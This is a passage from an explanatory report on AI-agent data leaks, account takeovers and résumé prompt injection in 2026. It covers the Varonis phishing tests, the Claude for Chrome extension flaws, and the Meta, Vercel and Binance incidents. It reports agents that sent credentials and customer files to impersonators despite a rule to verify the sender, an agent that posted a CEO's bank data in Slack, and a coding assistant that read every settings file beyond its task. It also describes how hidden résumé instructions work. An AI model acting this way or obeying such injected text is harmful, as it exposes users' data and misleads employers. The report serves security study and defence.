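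*ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in an OECD incident database, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred", which would mean that criminals exploited the vulnerability before researchers did. The summary is labelled as AI-written, names no victim and quotes nothing from OpenAI. Radware's technical account describes only demonstrations.

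The mistake may come from Radware's press release, which quotes one of the company's vice presidents on a "dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting" (Radware, 2026). The vice president was describing companies' general inability to see what their agents do, not ZombieAgent in particular. The release's legal notice uses the quoted sentence as its example of a forward-looking statement. Radware sells security products, so it had good reason to mention a real victim if it knew of one. ZombieAgent is therefore best treated as a demonstrated flaw with no known victims.

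### Asking the agent for the data

Criminals have long obtained passwords by pretending to be a colleague, a trick known as phishing. In June 2026, the security company Varonis tested whether phishing works on agents (*Phishing for Lobsters*, 2026). The company built an email agent on OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue had connected to her email. The researchers gave the agent its own Gmail inbox, filled with made-up business records, and it could reply to messages, use a browser and run commands.

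Varonis ran four scenarios with two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also compared two sets of standing instructions, one that covered only productivity and one that added phishing warnings and a requirement to verify the sender's identity before acting.

In the first scenario, the attacker posed as a team leader who needed access to a company system during an emergency. The message came from an outside Gmail account. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server login details. In the second, the attacker casually asked for a customer list to finish a presentation. The agent sent a file on 247 business customers, with contact details, contract dates and records of about $1.28 million in monthly revenue.

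The agent failed both tests under both sets of instructions. Varonis thinks the agent put resolving the emergency ahead of checking the sender, and the model later wrote in its reasoning that it had broken the rule. But urgency can't fully explain the failures, because the request for the customer list wasn't urgent. The agent didn't verify senders despite the written rule, even though a simple program could have compared the sender's domain with the company's.

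The agent did better against more technical tricks. One email offered a gift card through a fake website. With the security instructions, the agent blocked it immediately. Without them, it opened the site and filled in the form with invented login details, but eventually recognised the site as phishing. In the last scenario, the attacker tried to make it approve a malicious app through a genuine Google sign-in page. Under both sets of instructions, the agent checked where the approval would lead and stopped. It also consistently spotted messages that impersonated companies such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

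Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at spotting suspicious links but worse at noticing that a colleague is behaving oddly. The results fit this conclusion, but four scenarios are limited evidence. Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each one, so the test gives no attack success rate. The company sells data-security products and benefits when agents look unsafe, but it published the agents' successes as well as their failures, and the failures were clear.

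Varonis distinguishes this kind of phishing from indirect prompt injection but acknowledges a grey area. In the Varonis test, people sent requests to the agent, whose job was to answer them. A detector that looks for planted instructions may find nothing wrong with a polite request for a customer list. Whether the agent should send the list depends on who is asking and whether that person is allowed to have it, not on how the message is worded.

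The records were synthetic, so no customer lost anything. Varonis recommends changing the deployment, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to a new address. It didn't identify a bug for OpenClaw's developers to patch. The stricter instructions are worth having because they helped with the gift card, but Varonis warns that they were not a complete defence.

### Faults in the software around the model

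Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages and click on things in websites where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that another extension could start some of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks without the user asking, provided it had permission to run on Claude's website.

Claude for Chrome had nine such tasks. Three of them dealt with the user's Gmail, most recent Google document and calendar, according to The Hacker News (2026). By default, the user had to approve a task before Claude read anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran without a prompt. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

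These scores could overstate what an attacker gained. Manifold showed that it could start a task, which is different from receiving the user's mail. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one of the tasks, in which Claude looks through Gmail for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links. An attacker who started this task would interfere with a private inbox but wouldn't automatically get a copy of it. Neither article reports any victims.

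The attacker also couldn't write new instructions for Claude. Anthropic had removed that ability in May, after another security company, LayerX, found an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News acknowledges that this was an improvement.

Anthropic's response to Manifold was less satisfactory. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet Anthropic had marked its internal report on ClaudeBleed as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight more versions of the extension. The Hacker News also examined the extension and found the same. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly.

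Manifold also reported a second weakness, which could remove the approval step if combined with another bug. Anthropic closed this report too, arguing that only its own extension can change the setting involved. That was true at the time, and Manifold accepted that outsiders could not change it directly, but it worried that a single future mistake would let requests run without the user seeing them.

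The first flaw is better understood as an ordinary software fault than as indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classified it. The extension fails to check that a real person made the request. The attacker supplies no text for the model to obey, since Anthropic wrote the prompts for all nine tasks. Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models, and even a model that resisted every injection would have started the task.

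Anthropic released the extension for general use in August. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in Anthropic's current browser test, with safeguards on, no injection attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The announcement covers instructions hidden in web content and doesn't mention other extensions. Claude can now act without asking when a classifier classifies the action as safe and in line with the user's request. If the extension treats a forged request as the user's own, the classifier may compare the action against the wrong request.

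Other browsers have had similar problems. In September, the security company Forever Security reported that one malicious extension could take over AI features in five products, including Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) calls Comet the worst case, because the extension could both control the agent and read files on the computer. Google had fixed its flaw in January and Microsoft in July. The findings on the other three products come from Forever Security's own account. All five cases are demonstrations, and no real attacks are known.

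In each case, the user must already have installed a malicious extension. An extension with permission to read every website can already read the user's webmail, so the agent adds less risk for Gmail. The added risk is greater for files on the user's computer, or when the extension can run only on the AI company's website, because the agent then gives the extension access it didn't have before.

Weizman of Forever Security reported in *ThisBash Escape* in November that an extension could use a Claude feature called Dispatch to run code on a user's computer, even if the extension was installed on a different one. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the same design.

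*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a better model can't make up for weak software. The researchers tested OpenClaw and two related agent platforms with five models, planting fake credentials and tracking where they went. Overall attack success rates ranged from 20% to 70%. But malicious plug-ins, which run inside the agent's own program with all its privileges, succeeded every time on platforms without added protection, whichever model the agent used.

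### Leaks without an attacker

In October 2026, an AI agent posted the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack, though nobody had tricked it into doing so. According to *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026), the leak happened after several agents shared one cloud computer. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), attributes it to a mix-up between chat names. Both explanations could be right, if sharing the computer gave the agent access to the company's Slack and the mix-up sent Mac's financial details there.

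Mac is a real victim, whereas the records in the Varonis test were invented. The data stayed inside his company, but most people wouldn't want their staff to see their bank statements. A better injection detector would not have helped, because there was no injection. Denying the finance agent access to the company's Slack would have prevented the leak, whatever mistakes the agent made.

Agents can also expose data by collecting more than they need. In November, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed working passwords. The headline refers to the assistant's own confession, which is imperfect evidence because models can give inaccurate accounts of what they did. Still, an assistant that can't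 find one setting may plausibly read them all, and programmers often keep passwords among them.

Niu and colleagues test for something similar, which they call cross-boundary data flow. In these tasks, credentials leave the agent's environment because nothing checks what goes out. For example, an agent might send a message that its user wanted but include a password the recipient doesn't need. The researchers call all 406 of their tasks adversarial, so this isn't strictly a test of accidents. But the weakness doesn't depend on an attacker, because the agent uses one set of credentials for all its outside services and has no barrier between those services. The 20% to 70% range covers all four categories in the benchmark, so it isn't the rate for this category alone.

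An ordinary bug caused the leak with perhaps the widest reach. Companies can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention policies, rules on where sensitive material may go. From at least 21 January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite these restrictions. Inboxes were unaffected, but the sent messages presumably included earlier replies from other people, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

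Customers reported the problem. Microsoft logged it on 3 February, and within three hours it had found an error in its code and begun to deploy a fix, according to The Stack. The alert described the bug so blandly that it attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. On 19 February, the fix had still not reached some customers.

Microsoft later told The Stack that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said Copilot could return content from emails the user had written, which is much less serious than a leak to an outsider. Microsoft also said its "data protection policies remained intact", which is hard to accept because customers had set policies to keep these emails out of Copilot and the policies didn't work. Microsoft didn't say how many customers the bug affected.

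A company may have good reason to keep a message away from Copilot even when the employee can read it, because a summary can end up in a document that other people open. The label also limits what an attacker could reach through prompt injection, since a model can't leak an email that never enters its context. The bug removed that protection without an attack, and an employer relying on the label had no obvious way to know.

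Microsoft later announced that Copilot will tell users when a policy has excluded content. Companies can also use these policies to exclude emails from outside the organisation, which would block the route that EchoLeak used.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

A disclosure can prove that a leak was possible in a particular product at a particular time, but not how often such leaks happen. That would require a count of attacks and accidents across the product's users, which the researchers who disclosed these flaws had no access to. They were also looking for weaknesses, and an attack that works is much more likely to become a blog post than one that fails. Even a 100% success rate in a demonstration doesn't show how many criminals have tried the same attack.

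The known victims aren't a representative sample. Mac's leak came to light because it appeared in a channel that other people read, but a successful EchoLeak attack could have left the employee with nothing unusual to report. The lack of known victims of such attacks is somewhat reassuring, particularly if the company running the service has looked for them, but it would be more reassuring if the attacks were easier to notice.

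Companies often can't check for themselves whether an agent has leaked their data. Radware says ZombieAgent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have had no record of it on its own computers or network. Attacks on a browser agent do involve the user's computer, but researchers cited by TechRadar say the browser's activity and network connections can still look normal.

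A log may record the leak as an authorised action. If the Varonis agent had worked for a real company, the mail service's log would have shown the agent's account using a valid token to send a customer list to an outside address. The entry would have looked the same if the company had meant to send the list to an outside accountant. The destination may not look suspicious either, since data can also leave through a domain the company has approved.

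To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read and who had asked for the file. A log can record what the agent read, but this creates another copy of the private data. Niu and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents write logs without removing sensitive content, and their benchmark counts a credential in the log as a leak.

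## How accounts are taken over

In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of someone else's account. This can do more lasting damage than a leak. A thief who copies a mailbox gets the mail already in it, but one who controls the mailbox can also read new mail, write in the owner's name and perhaps lock the owner out.

EchoLeak and ZombieAgent had no known victims, but three account takeovers in 2026 did, and an AI tool played some part in each. At Meta, outsiders took advantage of an AI support tool's authority over other people's Instagram accounts. At the hosting company Vercel, an intruder got in with an access token stolen from an outside AI service. At the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, thieves who already controlled one employee's computer used the company's own AI tool to help them reach two others. None of the companies has reported that anyone planted instructions for a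 model to read, although the press called all three AI stories.

### Why the mailbox matters most

Most online services let people who have forgotten a password set a new one through a link in an email. Many also email a one-time code when somebody signs in from an unfamiliar device. Both methods protect an account only if nobody but the owner can read the owner's email. Anyone else who can read it may be able to get into the owner's shopping, social media and work accounts, and old receipts and newsletters show which accounts exist.

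An attacker only needs to read a user's email to take over accounts through password resets, so read-only access is less safe than it sounds. It stops an agent from sending email in its user's name, but someone who steals a read-only token can still open a reset message, and a manipulated agent can pass on the link if it has another way to send data out. Hiding passwords from the agent doesn't help either, because a reset replaces the password.

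No Gmail scope excludes security messages. The headers-only scope would hide most password reset links, but some services put the one-time code in the subject line. Gmail also has no scope that limits access by date, as the head of an email security company complains in Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email*. A date limit would protect old correspondence from a thief but do little to stop password resets, since the attacker can request a new one at any time.

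Two-factor authentication is better protection. A service that uses it asks for something besides the password, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone. It works against someone who has broken into the owner's mailbox only if the second factor isn't sent there too.

### The Instagram recovery tool

Attackers can take over an account if the service will send the password reset link to their mailbox instead of the owner's. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how this happened on Instagram.

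Meta had an AI-assisted support tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their accounts. A user could ask for a password reset link by email, but the system did not properly check that the address belonged to the account. When somebody gave an address that the account had never used, the system still sent the link there. The recipient could then choose a new password and, if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

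The takeovers could have happened at any time between 17 April and 31 May 2026, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to affected users. The entry for Meta in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the total number of people affected as 20,225, including 30 Maine residents.

That total is probably a maximum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says its figure of 37 people in the state is an upper bound, and it presumably counted the same way elsewhere. The figure covers users whose password somebody reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an outsider probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners, and Meta could not separate them all. The figure leaves out people whose second factor blocked an attacker after a password reset, so it isn't a count of attempts.

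Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, which briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The attackers also claimed to have taken several short account names, which collectors value, and put their combined resale value at more than half a million dollars.

For everyone else, the main loss was probably privacy. The outsiders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and Meta warned that they might also have got into connected Facebook and Threads accounts. The company told Nebraska it didn't know what, if anything, they had looked at.

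Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, the day instructions for the takeover began to spread on Telegram. It doesn't say how it found out, but the timing suggests that the publicity alerted it. By then, attackers had been able to exploit the flaw for more than six weeks.

### Did anyone trick the chatbot?

Krebs on Security reported that attackers had tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. A threat researcher quoted in the article said that such bots, like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. However, Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in another part of the software.

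A direct prompt injection normally gets a model to do something its developer didn't want, such as breaking a rule. This tool was meant to help people request reset links, so the case fits the definition only in the literal sense that the attackers typed requests and got what they asked for. The label would fit if Meta had told the model to verify that each person owned the account and the attackers had talked it out of doing so, but nothing Meta has published suggests this. According to Meta, ordinary code was responsible for that check, so even a model that resisted every trick would have passed on the same requests.

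"Confused deputy" is a much better description, whichever version is true. The recovery system was authorized to reset passwords on other people's accounts, and it used that authority on behalf of attackers who had none.

The disagreement matters because a patch can permanently fix a missing check, but not a model that can be persuaded. Meta's version seems more likely to be right. The company gave it in a formal letter to a state attorney general, and a missing check explains the takeovers without assuming the attackers were clever. The early reporting relied heavily on a video released by the attackers, who could see a chatbot agree to a request but not which part of Meta's software should have refused it. However, Meta has an obvious interest in how people see its AI, and no outsider has published an examination of the code.

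Meta's description of its recovery tool as having "functioned as intended" is generous, because the tool may have let strangers take over 20,225 accounts. The description is accurate only if the missing check was part of something other than the tool. Meta's notice to users blamed "a bug in our account recovery system" and didn't mention AI.

A plain web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse. The AI matters mainly because it is the reason this route existed. Instagram had so little human support that recovering an account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, and Meta put in a chatbot to handle the common cases. A support worker might have wondered why so many people wanted their reset links sent to new addresses. Meta replaced that worker with software, which checks for such patterns only if someone programs it to.

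### What protected users, and what Meta changed

Two-factor authentication stopped the takeovers because the reset gave attackers only a new password. To log in, they would also have needed the owner's phone or security key, which the recovery tool did not control. Meta's letter and the attackers' claims agree that two-factor authentication blocked the takeovers, which is fairly strong evidence because the two sides have little else in common. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest method Instagram offers, would probably have been enough.

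Two-factor authentication protected only the users who had turned it on, while checking that the address in the request matched the address on file would have protected everyone. This check needs only a little ordinary code, and it works regardless of what the model outputs, as long as it runs after the model requests the reset and before the reset happens.

On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had generated. It then made the owners of affected accounts pass a security check and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before bringing the tool back, and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. A week later it told users it had fixed the bug.

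A strict check also blocks legitimate users who are locked out of Instagram and have lost the mailbox they signed up with. They have a good reason to give a new address and need another way to prove who they are, but attackers will try to fake whatever proof Meta accepts.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The Vercel break-in began with Context.ai's AI Office Suite, which Vercel had never bought. The suite, released in June 2025, had agents that built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in outside applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, which holds a company's email and documents, appear to have allowed this.

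Somebody then broke into Context.ai. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when a program that steals saved logins infected a computer there. According to Security Point Break, an employee had downloaded what was supposed to be a video game tool. Neither company mentions the infection in its own statement.

Context.ai says it found and stopped an intruder in its cloud servers in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the consumer product. It did not conclude until 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken access tokens belonging to some of its users. One of those tokens was used to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

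According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Neither company explains how the attacker used the Google account to get into the Vercel account. The attacker could have, for example, reset the Vercel password by email or signed in to Vercel with the Google account.

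Once inside Vercel's systems, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs. Vercel describes the exposed variables as "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. They could include database passwords and keys to other services, and Vercel told customers to replace any such values. This affected even customers who had never used Context.ai, because one Vercel employee had tried it.

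| Who gave the trust | Who received it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel's customers | Vercel | The attacker read settings that could contain passwords |
| Vercel | Its employee | The company's settings allowed a very broad grant |
| The employee | Context.ai | The token covered far more than making documents required |
| Context.ai's users | Context.ai's servers | An intruder probably stole their tokens |

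The two statements agree on the sequence of events but differ in emphasis. Vercel stresses the break-in at Context.ai and the attacker's skill, and leaves out its own Workspace settings. Context.ai mentions those settings and points out that Vercel wasn't a customer. Both companies are protecting themselves, but each seems to be right about the other's mistake.

According to both companies, nobody manipulated a model. The thief could also have got in through a calendar app that held the same token. The AI product added a reason to grant so much access, because an agent that works across all of a person's applications needs permission for all of them.

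#### Which safeguard would have worked

Two-factor authentication protected many Instagram users, but it does little against a stolen token. A service asks for the second factor when the owner signs in, then issues a token that software can reuse without another sign-in. An expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK made this point about Vercel, adding that such tokens don't appear in login records and that thieves reached hundreds of companies in 2025 with tokens taken from another provider, Salesloft Drift. Changing the password isn't a reliable fix either, because tokens often keep working afterward.

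A shorter-lived token might have helped. Access tokens usually expire, but software with a refresh token can keep replacing them until somebody withdraws the permission. Aaron Parecki, who has worked on OAuth for years, told Security Point Break that these permissions last so long because designers wanted to spare users repeated requests for consent. Whether an earlier expiry would have helped in this case depends on dates that neither company has given. If every token had stopped working in March, when Context.ai discovered its intruder, that would have stopped a thief who waited until April, but not one who used the token on the day it was stolen.

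Narrower scope would have worked whatever the timing. If the token had covered only the documents the employee wanted help with, the thief would have got those and probably nothing more. Vercel could have enforced this by requiring an administrator to approve broad grants, which would also have alerted the company to the connection. Many employers don't know that such connections exist. In a survey by Material Security, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged grants of this kind a critical or significant risk, but 45% did nothing to monitor them at scale. The second figure is more believable, because the people responsible were admitting a lapse, whereas the first helps Material Security sell its monitoring product.

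Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for environment variables and a clearer activity log. Its investigation found a small number of further victims. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. Someone using the name of a known criminal group, ShinyHunters, had claimed responsibility and offered what they said was the stolen data for $2 million, but people previously linked to the group denied involvement.

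### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but not AI. A longer report on 3 November mentioned an AI tool. Muncaster (2026) describes that report in some detail in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

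| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | Role of Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of a wallet engineer through a tampered developer tool | None |
| September | Posed as recruiters and got a second engineer to download malware as a coding test | None |
| 20 October | Went from the second engineer's computer to those of the wallet engineer and a third colleague | Used on the way to both computers |
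| 29 October | Used the wallet engineer's stolen credentials to run a malicious script and drain the wallets | None reported |

Binance had caught the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed all his credentials, so any logins the attackers had stolen no longer worked. But the attackers still had the information they had gathered about his job and his colleagues.

There is little public information about the October step. Accounts of the report say that the attackers accessed an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the other two machines. The accounts don't explain what the tool was for, what it could reach or whether its model played any part in the attack. The attackers may have asked it for something in the engineer's name, in which case it was a confused deputy. They may equally have exploited an ordinary flaw in its software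 or found login details stored in it. Binance says it rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which could mean that the tool had too much access, though a company would probably do the same after any intrusion.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and a deployment permission that was too broad, and says that "none of it required a model". He thinks security experts have spent years asking what criminals could do with AI, and far less time asking what criminals could do with the AI their victims already use. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his account fits the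 published sequence of events well.

Some coverage overstated the AI tool's role. Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in the timeline that follows, the tool helps them get into two developers' systems, and they reach the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. It would be a mistake to count the $6.3 billion as a loss caused by AI, because the attackers had already spent months targeting Binance's staff and might have found another way into those two computers without the tool. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

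Several ordinary safeguards could have stopped the attack. The most obvious is to make access tokens expire quickly. The wallet engineer's computer held a token that allowed him to deploy new software. The attackers got into that computer on 20 October and used his stolen credentials on the 29th. A token that expired within a day would have been useless by then, although attackers who still controlled the computer could have waited for him to obtain another. A token that could not be used to run new code near the wallets would have been safer. So would a rule that each deployment there needs fresh confirmation on a separate device. A second factor at login offers less protection, because the attackers were working from computers that staff had already signed in to.

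One engineer's access to the AI tool should not have let anyone reach his colleagues' computers. Binance could have enforced that limit with ordinary access controls, without knowing whether the engineer or a thief was using the tool.

Segal would have stopped the attack earlier, at the coding test. He advises people to run a stranger's code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. He adds that engineers who suspect a test was malicious have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means telling their employer that they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

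## Manipulation of hiring and other personnel decisions

An applicant can manipulate a hiring system without stealing data or taking over an account. The result is a wrong hiring decision, which mostly harms other applicants for the same job.

The manipulator may be an ordinary applicant with no technical skill. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a researcher describes TikTok and YouTube videos that teach people to hide text in a résumé, and free templates that generate the hidden text. Employers can't protect themselves by refusing documents from strangers, because they have to read applications.

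A manipulated score is harder to detect than a leak, which often leaves evidence such as a message to an unknown address. The score looks like any other, and people disagree about which scores are right. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, asked three people with hiring experience to sort 61 pairings of a candidate and a job into strong matches, potential matches and non-matches. All three agreed on only 20. AI models were no more consistent. Three of them agreed on 96 of 463 pairings, and one accepted 80% of the candidates while another accepted 20%. An employer who notices a strange result therefore can't easily tell whether an applicant manipulated the model or the model is just bad at assessing candidates.

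### Hidden text and honest boasting

A hidden instruction tells the AI model how to judge the candidate, in text that a human reader won't see. This is indirect prompt injection, the same method that made agents leak email.

Keyword stuffing is older than prompt injection and doesn't give the model instructions. The applicant hides a list of skills, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, so that software searching for those words will find them. This is at least sneaky, and it is dishonest if the applicant lacks the skills.

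Visible self-promotion is a different case because a recruiter can read it and discount it. An applicant who openly claims to be outstanding has deceived nobody, even if a model gives the claim too much weight.

Some hidden text in résumés is accidental. Templates and file converters can leave behind fragments of a watermark or decorative text in the background colour. An applicant may also unknowingly download a template that contains hidden keywords. An employer who rejects such an applicant for cheating also makes a wrong decision.

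### How many résumés contain hidden text

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers, including a group at Duke, and the recruitment software company hireEZ. The team examined 196,682 real résumés with the names removed and flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, for prompt injection. The rate was 1.19% among résumés from hireEZ's candidate-matching product, which covered July 2024 to November 2025, and 0.91% among those from several employers' application systems, which went back to 2019.

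The researchers built two detectors. One applies simple rules to find text that is hard for a person to see, such as very small type or type that blends into the background, then asks a language model whether the text looks like deliberate manipulation. The other gives a model a picture of each page and the text that software extracts from the file, then asks it to find extracted text that is missing from the picture. For each résumé, the rule-based detector takes just over a second and costs a hundredth of a cent. The picture-based detector takes 25 seconds and costs more than a hundred times as much, so the researchers used the rule-based one for the full count.

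To check the detectors, they ran both on 62,029 résumés and read samples of the results.

| Detector result | Résumés | Read by a person | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rules flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the picture comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support this. They estimate that about 14% of the rule-based detector's flags are false alarms, and removing that share from the full count leaves roughly 0.9%. They also found no cases in 100 unflagged résumés, but this is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, in which case the detectors missed more cases than they found. About 1% is a sensible estimate, though the true figure could be somewhat lower or much higher.

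Even the confirmed cases don't prove intent, because a reviewer can see that somebody hid a list of skills but not whether it was the applicant or the template's designer. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Kingery's article.

In both sets of résumés, more than 90% of the flagged cases were hidden skills, experience or job requirements rather than instructions to a model. Based on the published percentages, about 140 résumés, or roughly 0.07%, contained such instructions. News reports could say that 1% of résumés contain prompt injection because Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as a type of it.

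#### The rate has fallen while the number has grown

Accounts of the trend conflict. According to the study's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, and Kingery reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. But the study's detailed results show the rate falling over that period. In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%.

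Both accounts can be true, because the estimated number of such résumés rose sevenfold while their rate fell by a third. If both figures are right, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise mostly reflects how many applications the product handled and doesn't show that applicants became less honest, though it still matters to whoever has to check the files.

The rates for 2019 also show that hidden text predates chatbots. Applicants were already using it to fool keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 peak and that fear of getting caught then lowered the rate. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either.

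They also didn't test whether the hidden text worked. Their data contained no hiring decisions, and they chose not to experiment on live hiring systems because this could have harmed real applicants. Neil Gong, a co-author, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence of that. It shows that people try to manipulate hiring software, but doesn't identify anyone who got a job this way. For most of the attacks on email agents, it isn't known whether anyone has tried them outside research.

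### Who loses a place

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect with invented candidates. They gave a model an advertisement for an IT support job and ten résumés in random order, and told it to rank all ten without ties. They then added one sentence to a résumé, without adding any qualification, and compared its new rank with its old one. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

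When all ten candidates had five years of experience, a single added sentence often worked very well.

| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained | Share of rounds with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

A gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum. The average place in a ranking of ten is 5.5, so a sentence that always put its candidate first would gain 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore put the altered résumé at or near the top almost every time, whether the added sentence was simple praise or an instruction. The praise is hard to call an attack, since many honest applicants write something similar in their covering letters, and a model that ranks people by how highly they speak of themselves is flawed even if nobody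 is cheating.

Each place the manipulator gains moves another candidate down. Suppose an employer will interview the top three of ten equally qualified candidates, and candidate F, ranked sixth, adds a sentence that moves F up four places.

| Place | Original ranking | Ranking after F adds the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | F |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | E | D |
| 6 | F | E |
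| 7 to 10 | G, H, I, J | G, H, I, J |

If the model leaves the other candidates in their original order, B, C, D and E each drop one place, but only C loses an interview. C has done nothing wrong and will get the same rejection as the other unsuccessful candidates. F is as well qualified as C, so the employer has lost little and has no reason to notice. Baxi and colleagues measured the manipulator's gain but not the effect on other people.

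The employer also suffers when candidates' qualifications differ. In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. An added instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places on average in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. If the model otherwise ranked candidates by experience, the weaker five would average eighth place, so a gain of that size would put one of them near the top. According to the paper's summary, weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result but better fits GPT-4o-mini's gain of 2.6 places. Simple praise had no effect on GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the weaker candidates.

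#### What happens when everyone does it

The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so. Part of this is arithmetic. If *k* candidates use a sentence that works perfectly, they fill the top *k* places, and their average place is (*k* + 1)/2. Their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2

The average gain falls from 4.5 places when one of the ten candidates uses the manipulation to 2.5 when five do, one when eight do and zero when all ten do, because only one candidate can rank first.

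Having fewer candidates to pass explains only part of the decline. The sentence also seems to lose its effect on the model when it no longer makes a candidate stand out. If it had worked perfectly, about two-thirds of the eight users would still have moved up slightly, by passing at least one of the two candidates who hadn't used it, but the share in the experiment was much lower.

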